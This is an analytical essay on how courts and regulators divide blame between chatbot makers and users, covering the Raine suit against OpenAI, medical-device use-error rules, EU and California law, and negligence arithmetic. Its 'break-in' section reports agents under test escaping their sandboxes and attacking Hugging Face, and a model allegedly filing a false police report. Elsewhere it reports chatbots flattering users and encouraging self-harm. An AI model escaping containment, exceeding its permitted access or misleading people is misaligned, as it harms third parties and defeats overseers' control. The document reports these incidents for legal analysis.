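Whether a person's checking was "adequate" also depends partly on whether the chatbot warned her. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) reports tests run between February and April 2025 on models that five companies had released since 2022. Each model answered 500 medical questions, based on common online searches, three times. The only model from 2022, GPT-3.5 Turbo, included a disclaimer in 26.3% of its answers. The average was 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for those from 2024 and 0.97% for those from 2025.

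The researchers counted as disclaimers only explicit statements about the model's limits, for example that it was not qualified to give medical advice. They didn't count suggestions to see a doctor, although these may be more useful to a patient. An answer that included advice to go straight to hospital could therefore still count as having no disclaimer.

The decline also varied by subject. GPT-3.5 Turbo included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health, but in only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions. The rate for questions like Bowen Wan's about her epilepsy drug was therefore already too low to fall much further.

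The study's results for medical images are less reliable. The paper reports that 2025 models included disclaimers for an average of 1.05% of images, but one of the four models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, included them for 68.8% of chest X-rays and about a quarter of mammograms and skin images. Averaging the four models' published rates gives about 10%, which would still be a decline from 19.6% for 2023 models.

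Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou sent their questions through the API, so they measured only the warnings in the answers, not those elsewhere on the screen. A ChatGPT user could have received an answer with no disclaimer and still seen the general notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so its figures may not apply to the chatbots people use now.

The experiments on warnings suggest that a familiar notice may do little. But a company's claim that a user ignored a warning is about one person and one conversation, so it could be settled with the chat log and a record of what was on the user's screen, but not with an average disclaimer rate.

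## The user-error defence in lawsuits

A lawsuit can reveal more about the cause of a single harm than usage statistics can, because both sides can examine the chat log and question witnesses about what happened outside it. But court files mix claims of different strength. An allegation is what the person suing says happened. In its answer, the defendant gives its side and raises any defences it may want to use later. A finding is what a judge, jury or tribunal decides. The suits against OpenAI have produced many allegations and several answers, but apparently no finding yet on how to divide the blame between ChatGPT and a user.

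### What each side has to prove

Suppose a chatbot tells a man that twice the safe dose of a painkiller is fine. He takes it, damages his liver and sues in California.

He could claim a design defect, meaning that the company's design made the product unreasonably dangerous. California law lets him prove this in two ways. He can show that the chatbot was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. Or he can show that the design caused his injury, and then the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Under the second test, the jury can consider whether a safer design was feasible, such as a chatbot that checks doses against a drug database.

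He could also claim failure to warn, meaning that the company didn't adequately warn of a danger that it knew or should have known about and that ordinary users wouldn't recognise. He can bring both claims under negligence, which requires proof that the company was careless, or under strict liability, which doesn't.

Whichever claim the plaintiff chooses, he has to prove causation. For failure to warn, he must show that a better warning would have changed what he did. The experiments on warnings could therefore help either side. Kıyak and colleagues found that medical students changed their diagnoses about as often with a "ChatGPT can make mistakes" notice as without it. If notices do so little, a company deserves little credit for displaying one, but a plaintiff will also struggle to prove that a similar notice would have prevented the harm.

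The misuse defence is the company's most powerful way of blaming the user, but it is narrow. Under California's standard jury instructions, the company must prove that the misuse was "so highly extraordinary" that it could not reasonably have foreseen it. A company that proves this pays nothing, while foreseeable misuse only gives the jury a reason to reduce the damages. Showing that the user broke the terms of use is therefore not enough for a complete defence, and a company that bans a use has usually foreseen it.

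Comparative fault rules determine the size of the reduction. Suppose the man's losses come to $10 million and the jury puts 70% of the blame on him. Under pure comparative fault, which California uses, the company pays 30%, or $3 million. Many other states bar a plaintiff who is mostly at fault from recovering anything, so there the company would pay nothing.

| User's share of the blame | Company pays under pure comparative fault | Company pays where a plaintiff mostly at fault is barred |
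|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10 million | $10 million |
| 45% | $5.5 million | $5.5 million |
| 55% | $4.5 million | Nothing |
| 70% | $3 million | Nothing |

If the company's description of the user's conduct persuaded a jury to raise the user's share of fault from 45% to 55%, the company would save $1 million in California and $5.5 million in a state with a bar.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from talking to his family, helped him plan his death and offered to write a suicide note. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they also allege that OpenAI had technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material but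 chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. Proving this would support their design-defect claim by showing that a safer design was available.

Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint* brings the design-defect and failure-to-warn claims under both strict liability and negligence. If a court decides that strict liability doesn't apply to ChatGPT, the Raines can still rely on negligence.

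OpenAI answered on 25 November 2025. Its main argument, as reported in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), was that a full reading of the chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause the death. The company said Adam had told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it, and that people he trusted had ignored his requests for help. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times". The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* adds that, in OpenAI's account, he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings.

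The answer also blamed the user directly. Tangermann's *OpenAI Says Boy's Death Was His Own Fault for Using ChatGPT Wrong* quotes OpenAI's argument that, to the extent anything could be called a cause, the harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. The company said he had broken its terms by using ChatGPT while underage, and that it prohibits use for suicide or self-harm. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that OpenAI also cited the clause telling users not to rely on output as their only source of facts.

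Tangermann's headline is blunter than the filing, in which OpenAI argues conditionally and allows that misuse may have been only part of the cause. Defence lawyers routinely plead every defence they might need, because they can lose the right to raise one they leave out. The list of defences is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI's staff believe about Adam's death, but it is good evidence that a company can use its terms of use to describe a death as the user's error, even when its engineers test the model for the same harm.

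The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". He also said the company had ignored the family's evidence that it rushed GPT-4o to market without full testing and twice changed its Model Spec to require ChatGPT to discuss self-harm.

If Edelson is right about the Model Spec, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that such conversations were unforeseeable. But the rule to keep talking might be reasonable, because ending the chat whenever someone mentions suicide could leave that person alone at the worst moment. Adam's parents would still need to show that ChatGPT talked to him in a dangerous way, as they allege it did in its final conversations with him.

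The argument about his age has a similar weakness, because OpenAI could easily have foreseen that a 16-year-old would use ChatGPT. Several states complain that it gave its app age ratings of 12+ and 13+. Minors can also usually cancel a contract, so the terms may not bind Adam's family as a contract. OpenAI could still cite them to show how it told people to use the product.

The 100 referrals are harder to interpret. They could show that ChatGPT repeatedly urged Adam to accept help, or that it detected the danger 100 times and continued the conversation anyway. To tell which, a jury would need to know how many messages came between the referrals, what ChatGPT wrote in those messages and whether the referrals continued to the end. The count alone leaves out this context, as does a system-card score based on single replies.

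The full transcripts might answer these questions. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the parents' complaint quoted selectively from the chats and that OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal. In December, the company added that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed. So both sides have said they want the court to see more of the record.

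### The San Francisco proceeding

In November 2025 seven other plaintiffs asked for a single court to handle their cases against OpenAI. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT with features that made people psychologically dependent, such as a memory for intimate details, human-like mannerisms, constant availability and "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions". Their petition also refers to "overreliance" and "role confusion", which can sound like user error but which the plaintiffs present as results of the design.

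OpenAI supported the request, while the Raines and a bank suing on behalf of a murdered woman's estate opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy granted it in February 2026. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists 12 cases, now known as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, No. 5431. The order put the cases under common management and paused them until a new judge took over, but it did not decide who was at fault.

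In August, San Francisco judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers in the ChatGPT product liability cases, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The proceeding, in which Microsoft is also a defendant, had grown to 33 lawsuits by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

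OpenAI's defences won't fit every user equally well, though the petitioners expect it to use the same ones in every case. The family in the Focal's report is suing over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who began using ChatGPT for schoolwork. The family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say that he had no history of mental-health problems and that ChatGPT led him into dark philosophical conversations without prompting. If they can prove this, OpenAI won't be able to point to long-standing suicidal thoughts as it does in Raine. Tech Justice Law also filed suits for Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who allege that ChatGPT caused their psychosis. Both are recovering, so they can testify about what they believed and why. In the cases over deaths, the lawyers have to infer this from chat logs and other people's memories.

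### Is a chatbot a product?

OpenAI argues in the San Francisco proceeding that ChatGPT is a "software-based service". Product liability law generally doesn't apply to services, so the plaintiffs could lose their strict-liability claims if Judge Schulman agrees. He doesn't appear to have ruled yet. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) and SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describe how other courts have reached different answers about chatbots and social media.

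| Case | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobs v. Meta (2023) | California state court | Dismissed a negligent-design claim because Facebook was more like a service |
| Social media addiction litigation (2023) | Federal court in California | Considered separately whether each disputed feature was a product |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025) | Federal court in Florida | Treated a chatbot as a product for claims about specific design features |
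| K.G.M. v. Meta (2026) | California state court | Would not extend product liability to social media, but the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent |

Garcia is the closest precedent, since it also concerned a teenager who died by suicide after using a chatbot. But the judge decided only whether the claims could proceed, and so had to assume that the mother's allegations were true. The defendants later agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective or caused the death. The ruling also doesn't bind a California court.

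K.G.M. suggests that the plaintiffs could lose the argument over products and still win. They would then have to prove that OpenAI was careless, so the company's tests and its reasons for not running others would matter more.

Even if ChatGPT is a product, its design may be hard to identify. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that developers don't know precisely why a model makes the choices it does. Unlike a carmaker, which can identify the bolt that failed, an AI company may be unable to explain why its model wrote a particular sentence.

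This objection is stronger against some claims than others. OpenAI decided to give ChatGPT a memory, and people can question that decision without understanding the model's inner workings. The company withdrew its sycophantic April 2025 update and then traced the problem partly to a training signal based on users' ratings. This suggests a developer can sometimes link bad behaviour to a particular choice it made. The problem with the update doesn't show what caused Adam Raine's death, which happened two weeks before OpenAI finished releasing it.

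### People who followed false advice

Medical-advice suits rely on many of the same legal theories, but the user's alleged mistake is more ordinary. Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, blames ChatGPT in his suit for a delay in treatment. He alleges that ChatGPT often mixed medical advice with spiritual guidance, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. If so, it may have gained his trust by appealing to his faith, which a test of medical accuracy wouldn't detect.

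Winters has to show that he would have gone to hospital earlier without ChatGPT and that earlier treatment would have helped. OpenAI can reply that a reasonable person with worrying symptoms would have seen a doctor whatever a chatbot said. OpenAI would find that argument harder to use against Bowen Wan's parents if they can prove that ChatGPT advised her not to tell her doctor.

A Canadian tribunal has already rejected a version of this defence, though in a much smaller case. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot said customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline did not give the discount after travel, and it refused to pay.

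Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said, and that the correct policy was on another page of its website, which the chatbot had linked to. The British Columbia tribunal rejected the first argument, which it said suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It also found no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. It held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada said it would comply.

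The tribunal in *Moffatt* held the company at fault for the false answer and made no deduction for the customer's failure to click the link. But a Canadian small-claims decision doesn't bind American courts, and people have good reason to think that an airline knows its own fares. OpenAI doesn't claim similar authority on anyone's medication, and it tells users in its terms to check the output. A judge could therefore accept the reasoning in *Moffatt* and still decide that a patient should have called a pharmacist.

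### When the victim is someone else

The user-error defence works differently when the person who relied on the AI wasn't the person who got hurt. In the best-known decided example, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida in 2019 with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

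In *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla blamed the driver, McGee. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which McGee's share of the blame did not reduce. The trial judge later refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla said it would appeal, so these amounts may not be final.

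Tesla persuaded the jury that the driver, McGee, was mostly at fault, but it still faced a bill of $243 million, partly because the victims had done nothing wrong. If McGee had himself been injured and sued under the same pure comparative-fault rule, he could have recovered only a third of his compensatory damages. Under the stricter rule Florida adopted in 2023, he would have recovered nothing.

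Two suits against OpenAI over the same event could produce a similar contrast. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. His estate alleges in federal court that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him. A judge has let that suit continue, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The executor of Adams's estate is suing separately in the San Francisco proceeding. If a jury put most of the blame on Soelberg, his estate could lose most or all of its damages. Adams's estate would be in a stronger position, because it was her son who believed the chatbot. Both estates would still have to overcome the arguments that the killing was Soelberg's own act and that ChatGPT was too remote a cause.

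OpenAI is making a related argument about malicious misuse. A woman is suing the company over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

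OpenAI's defence here depends on what it could have known, so it doesn't need to show that the user trusted ChatGPT too much. A company that monitors conversations for signs of violence may prevent an attack, but if it misses one, the monitoring records could help a plaintiff prove that it should have known. That gives companies a reason not to monitor, although a company that deliberately avoids looking may have trouble convincing a jury that it took reasonable care.

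### The states' case against OpenAI's safety claims

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. They coordinated the suits, share the same outside lawyers and use large identical passages, so the eight complaints aren't independent assessments of the evidence. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main allegation as deception. The states say OpenAI promoted its products as safe when they were harmful, and as generally "trustworthy and reliable" when they weren't.

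The states allege, among other harms, that ChatGPT encouraged suicide, violence and delusions, and gave dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. They also treat ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged. Iowa has a separate claim about how the company tested autonomous agents.

Blaming users is less useful against this kind of suit. If a man takes bad tax advice from ChatGPT after OpenAI has told the public that it is reliable, his trust is what a successful deception would produce. OpenAI could respond that it also published warnings, system cards and terms telling people to check the output, so nobody who read them would have been misled. A court would then have to compare OpenAI's marketing with its terms. Differences between company documents, which might otherwise seem like ordinary legal caution, could become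 evidence of deception.

The states also allege that OpenAI broke a pledge to devote a larger share of its computing power to safety research. Proving this would probably require internal records of how the company used its computers. Those records might show whether OpenAI devoted more resources to the harms it measured, which its published research can't reveal. The complaints alone are no better evidence of that pattern than the company's denials would be.

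### A break-in without a user

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their supposedly isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*).

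No customer had trusted a false answer or broken the terms of use. OpenAI was running the agents itself, so if anyone counts as the user, it is OpenAI. The company could still dispute whether it should have foreseen the attack. It might also argue that weak security at Hugging Face contributed to the damage, which would blame the victim instead of the user. Or it could try to separate its own decisions from the agents'. Air Canada lost a similar argument, although an agent that disobeys its instructions is a harder case than a chatbot that misstates a fare.

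Four advocacy groups are also suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies over such incidents. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that OpenAI took days to discover the July attack. It also cites later reports about other companies' models, one of which allegedly sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups want a court order, not damages, so the court would have no award to divide by comparative fault. Their case depends on whether the companies acted unlawfully, regardless of how carefully their customers behave.

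### Safety tests as evidence

No court appears to have relied on a system card or a company's internal safety test to decide who was at fault for harm caused by a chatbot. In *Moffatt*, Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked or how often it was wrong. That may change with the coordinated cases against OpenAI, which are still at an early stage. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that plaintiffs will ask for model cards, internal safety evaluations and records of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

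Published test results could help plaintiffs show that the company knew about a danger and that a safer design was feasible. OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o, for example, discussed emotional reliance, so the company would have trouble arguing that nobody could have foreseen it. ChatGPT's score on emotional reliance nearly doubled between August and October 2025, so someone harmed in between could ask why the August model wasn't as good. OpenAI could fairly reply that it chose difficult cases for the test, and that it couldn't release improvements before making them.

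Fixing a product can also create evidence against the company. After the Raines sued, OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT. US courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later repair to prove negligence, because allowing it would discourage repairs. But California's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's version of this rule doesn't apply to strict liability claims. The argument over whether ChatGPT is a product could therefore affect how much the jury hears about OpenAI's later improvements.

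A company that ran no tests wouldn't necessarily be safer in court. The coordinated plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing, so a thorough system card could help the defence. The legal risk may be greatest for a company that finds a serious problem and releases the product without fixing it.

The acceptance rate would be especially useful in a dispute over user error. Under comparative fault, the question is whether the user behaved as a reasonable person would. If a company's own study found that 60% of people accepted a certain kind of wrong dose, its lawyers would struggle to portray one patient who did so as unusually careless. They would have a much better argument if only 2% accepted it. The figure wouldn't decide the case, because common behaviour can still be unreasonable, as speeding is. But a company that suspects its acceptance rate is high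 has a legal reason not to measure it, even if it could easily afford the study.

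## What laws require companies to foresee and test

A regulator can ask for a company's tests before a product goes on sale, while a court looks at them only after someone has been hurt. Medical device regulators have long expected manufacturers to test for users' mistakes. AI laws often require companies to anticipate such mistakes but seldom require anyone to watch a person use the product.

### Use error in medical devices

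Medical device regulators speak of "use error", which, unlike "user error", leaves open who was at fault. *Human Factors*, a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) page on reporting device problems, describes a nurse who misunderstood an infusion pump's default settings, so that a patient received three times the intended dose. The pump had not malfunctioned, but the FDA still wants such events reported because a poor design may have caused the mistake and other nurses may repeat it.

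The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) defines a use error by what happened, regardless of whether the user was careless. A use error occurs when a user does something the manufacturer didn't expect, or fails to do something it did expect. The result must also be one that the user didn't expect, that could have caused harm, and that was not caused by device failure alone.

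The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 62366-1 separates use error from "abnormal use". In the 2020 version (IEC, 2020), normal use includes use errors, so a nurse who misreads a pump's screen is still using the pump normally. Abnormal use is a deliberate act or omission that violates normal use and that the manufacturer can't reasonably do more to control through the interface. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, gives the example of a hospital technician who disables a respirator's safety alarms because they are distracting.

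The definition of abnormal use depends on what the manufacturer can control. The Johner Institute finds this odd, but the condition stops a manufacturer from calling a use abnormal just because the user ignored the manual. The manufacturer must also have run out of reasonable ways to improve the interface.

The standard doesn't apply to ordinary chatbots, but it suggests how to classify their users' actions. IEC lists deliberate disregard of safety information as an example of abnormal use. Someone who reads a chatbot's warning and consciously ignores it might fit this category, while someone who has stopped noticing the warning has made a use error. OpenAI says Adam Raine disguised his intentions to get past ChatGPT's warnings. If so, he acted deliberately, but OpenAI would still have to show that a better design could not reasonably have stopped him.

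Even abnormal use can be foreseeable. A related standard, ISO 14971, requires manufacturers to consider misuse that results from "readily predictable human behaviour", whether or not it is deliberate. The Johner Institute's example is a patient who shares a lancet for blood samples with relatives, although the instructions say to use it only once. The manufacturer doesn't have to include this misuse in its usability tests, but must include it in its risk analysis.

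### Testing devices on people

The FDA recommends a final test with people if a mistake in using a device could cause serious harm. The participants should represent the intended users and work with the final design in realistic conditions. The manufacturer's own employees normally can't take part. If real users would have the manual, participants should have it too, but nobody should tell them to read it.

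The FDA recommends testing with at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, and counts professionals and patients as separate groups. With 15 people, a test has a 79% chance of revealing a mistake that 10% of users make, but only a 14% chance of revealing one that 1% make. A test this small also gives a poor estimate of how common a mistake is. If three of the 15 make it, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 48%.

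The test therefore shows what can go wrong and why, but it doesn't provide a reliable acceptance rate. The FDA considers the probability of a use error very difficult to determine, and tells manufacturers to give more weight to how severe the harm would be. MedTech Intelligence argues that nobody can ask 10,000 people to program an infusion pump just to count a rare mistake. A chatbot company has records of far more than 10,000 conversations, so it has less reason to give up on estimating probability, although it often can't see what users did afterwards.

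If a test reveals a dangerous mistake, the FDA prefers a design change, then a protective measure such as an alarm. Training and warnings in the manual come last, because they depend on people remembering them. UXPA's *Total Recall* describes blood glucose meters that let people change the units of measurement without realising it. The two common units differ by a factor of about 18. The FDA required manufacturers to remove the feature, so some travellers now need two meters.

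Michael Wiklund, a human factors engineer quoted in MedTech Intelligence's *Medical Device Use Error*, estimates that the user is solely responsible for about one use error in 100. This is a rough guess from someone who redesigns devices for a living, and the user and the design may share the blame in many of the other cases.

The FDA reissued its guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* in August 2026. According to Research Collective, a human factors consultancy, the new version brought the definition of abnormal use into line with the IEC's. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA still expects tests with representative users. The guidance is a recommendation, so manufacturers can use another method that satisfies the law.

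Manufacturers don't have to repeat the whole test after every change. *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes separate guidance from May on what to submit to the FDA. If a modified device's existing safeguards still work, the manufacturer can consider using objective evidence to explain why a new test is unnecessary. A similar rule could help AI companies that release a model every few weeks, but they would need evidence that people still catch the new model's mistakes, which a better benchmark score wouldn't provide.

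Most of this doesn't apply to a general chatbot. Whether US law treats software as a medical device depends largely on its maker's intended use, so OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT is not for diagnosis or treatment may help keep it outside the device rules. This is some of the clearest support for the framing hypothesis, because how the company describes the product's role affects which tests the regulator expects, even if millions of people use it in another role.

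### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to consider foreseeable misuse when they make "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and education. SpringLex's *Article 14 Human oversight*, an annotated copy of part of the Act, defines foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. A recruiter who accepts every ranking from a system meant only to assist her could therefore be misusing it in a way its maker should have expected.

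The European Commission's *Article 9* requires a provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market, to evaluate the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse. The provider must also test the system before release against metrics and thresholds it has set in advance. But those thresholds have to suit the system's *intended purpose*, and testing in real-world conditions is optional. The provider of a hiring system might estimate how often recruiters will accept bad rankings of applicants, but test only whether the rankings are accurate.

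The Act addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system too much. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider of a high-risk system must enable the people who oversee it to "remain aware" of this possible tendency. The Commission proposed this wording in April 2021, and Microsoft's 2022 Standard uses almost the same words, so Microsoft may have described automation bias as a human tendency because it was preparing for the law. If so, regulation influenced both the description and the tests, which is one rival explanation for any link between them.

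It is unclear how to check whether an overseer remains aware of automation bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two extremes. An auditor could tick a box to confirm that someone has told the overseer about the bias, or researchers could have overseers monitor the system for a set time and count the errors they catch and correct. The checklist takes few resources but may not reduce any risk. The monitoring test requires people trained in psychology or user research, and a result from a hospital may not apply to a bank. Langer and colleagues suggest using the monitoring test when the checklist doesn't give a clear answer. They also warn that without concrete standards, a company could justify almost any arrangement after the fact.

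These rules don't apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them, citing delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities. The start date for systems classified by their use, such as hiring software, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI that is part of regulated products, such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Most systems already on the market by the new dates will be exempt unless their makers change the design significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. The same amendments require companies to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but not to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

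Even in 2028, the rules on overseers will do little for someone who asks a general chatbot about her medication at home, because no employer has assigned a person to oversee the system and a general chatbot isn't normally classed as high-risk. The Act does require the company to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious, but that corrects only one kind of mistaken belief.

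### The EU's new liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so European courts won't need to decide whether it is one, a question OpenAI has raised in San Francisco. An injured person can claim compensation without proving that the company was careless, and injury includes medically recognised psychological harm.

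The Directive doesn't require a company to test anything, but it makes a lack of evidence risky. If a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* highlights another presumption, which applies when an AI system's complexity makes it excessively difficult to explain how it caused the harm. The claimant still has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the company can then try to rebut the presumption.

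A court has to consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use, which the Directive's introductory text says can include misuse caused by a lack of concentration. The same text says that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. But companies can still use user error as a defence, because a court can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault.

The Directive may also be of limited help against false advice, because its introductory text excludes mere information from the definition of a product. In 2021, under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that telling readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes did not make a newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could argue that a wrong dose is the same kind of mistake. The patient could reply that the newspaper only printed the advice, whereas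 the chatbot's software produced it.

### California's laws and the NIST profile

California's law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell people that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might be misled. They must also have a procedure to prevent content about suicide and self-harm and to refer people in crisis to help. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break. The law also allows injured users to sue.

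These duties mainly concern warnings and procedures. But from July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made, and they must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation. That comes closer to measuring the user's condition than most rules on AI do. The number of referrals, like the 100 in the Raine case, still won't show whether anyone accepted the help.

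A second California law, Assembly Bill 316, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else, including the user, was at fault.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary profile of generative AI risks in 2024. It lists "confabulation", its word for hallucination, separately from problems in how people interact with AI, such as automation bias, overreliance and emotional entanglement. It also suggests field tests of how people interpret AI output and what they do next. The binding AI laws are less explicit about testing how people respond to AI.

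| Rule | Legal force | Tests on people | Tests on outputs | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device guidance | Recommendation | Yes, at least 15 from each user group | Left to other device rules | Least preferred remedy |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not specified | Yes, against thresholds set in advance | Information and, where appropriate, training |
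| EU Product Liability Directive | Binding for products marketed from 9 December 2026 | None | None | Can't make a defective product safe |
| California companion chatbot law | Binding since January 2026 | None, but operators must measure suicidal ideation | None specified | Yes |
| California law on the autonomy defence | Binding since January 2026 | None | None | None |
| NIST generative AI profile | Voluntary | Suggested | Suggested | Suggested |

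### The negligence formula

Where a law doesn't specify a test, a US court may have to decide whether a reasonable company would have run one. A formula from the American judge Learned Hand gives one way to decide whether a company owed a precaution:

B < P × L

Under the Hand formula, a company is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L).

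The probability of harm, P, depends on users as well as the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot answers 10 million questions about medicines a year and gets 1% wrong. One in 1,000 people who accept a wrong answer ends up in hospital, at a cost of $50,000. A feature that checks doses against a drug database would cost $600,000 a year and prevent half of these hospitalizations.

| Acceptance rate | Hospital cases a year | Total loss | Loss the feature prevents | Is the feature owed? |
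|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | $250,000 | $125,000 | No |
| 24% | 24 | $1.2 million | $600,000 | Break-even |
| 40% | 40 | $2 million | $1 million | Yes |

A company that expects people to check every answer, as its terms tell them to, might assume an acceptance rate of 5%. If the real rate is 40%, it will wrongly conclude that the feature isn't worth the money. It would make much the same mistake if it classified most of the hospital cases as user error and left them out of the count. (Ignoring users can also have the opposite effect, since a company that treated every wrong answer as an accepted one would set P too high.)

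To avoid this mistake, the company needs to know only whether the acceptance rate is above 24%. If the true rate is 40%, a study of about 60 volunteers who each make one decision would have an 80% chance of showing that it is above 24% at the usual level of statistical significance. Cost is a weaker excuse for skipping this study than for skipping a comparison of two designs, where detecting a small improvement can take thousands of people.

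The formula can apply to the user too. Ringing a pharmacist takes a few minutes, which is a small burden compared with the risk of a dangerous dose. But Htin points out that some checks are impossible. If a hospital buys an AI tool because it detects tumours that doctors can't see, no reasonable amount of effort will let a doctor verify its answer. Htin argues that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm with the least burden, usually the developer, since one change to a model can save every user from having to check.

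Htin hopes that clearer duties would make a breach "mathematically evident". That seems too optimistic while nobody has a good estimate of P.

### Does liability discourage testing?

A company's lawyers might argue against measuring the acceptance rate as follows:

1. Liability depends on whether the company could have foreseen the harm.
2. An internal test proves that the company did foresee it.
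3. The company is therefore safer if it doesn't test.

The first premise is only partly right. Courts judge negligence by what a reasonably careful company would have foreseen, so a company can't avoid liability by choosing not to look. In the example above, a court could apply the 40% rate even if the company had honestly assumed 5%. Under the EU Directive, a company can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, but that defence depends on the state of scientific knowledge, not on what its own staff knew.

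Evidence other than a company's internal tests can also prove foresight. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, advises companies to look for risks in court cases, public incident databases and reports from outside groups. Htin would go further and treat a failure as a known risk once it has appeared in such a database often enough. After years of research and news coverage, and with dozens of lawsuits pending, a chatbot company would struggle to claim that it did not know about overreliance.

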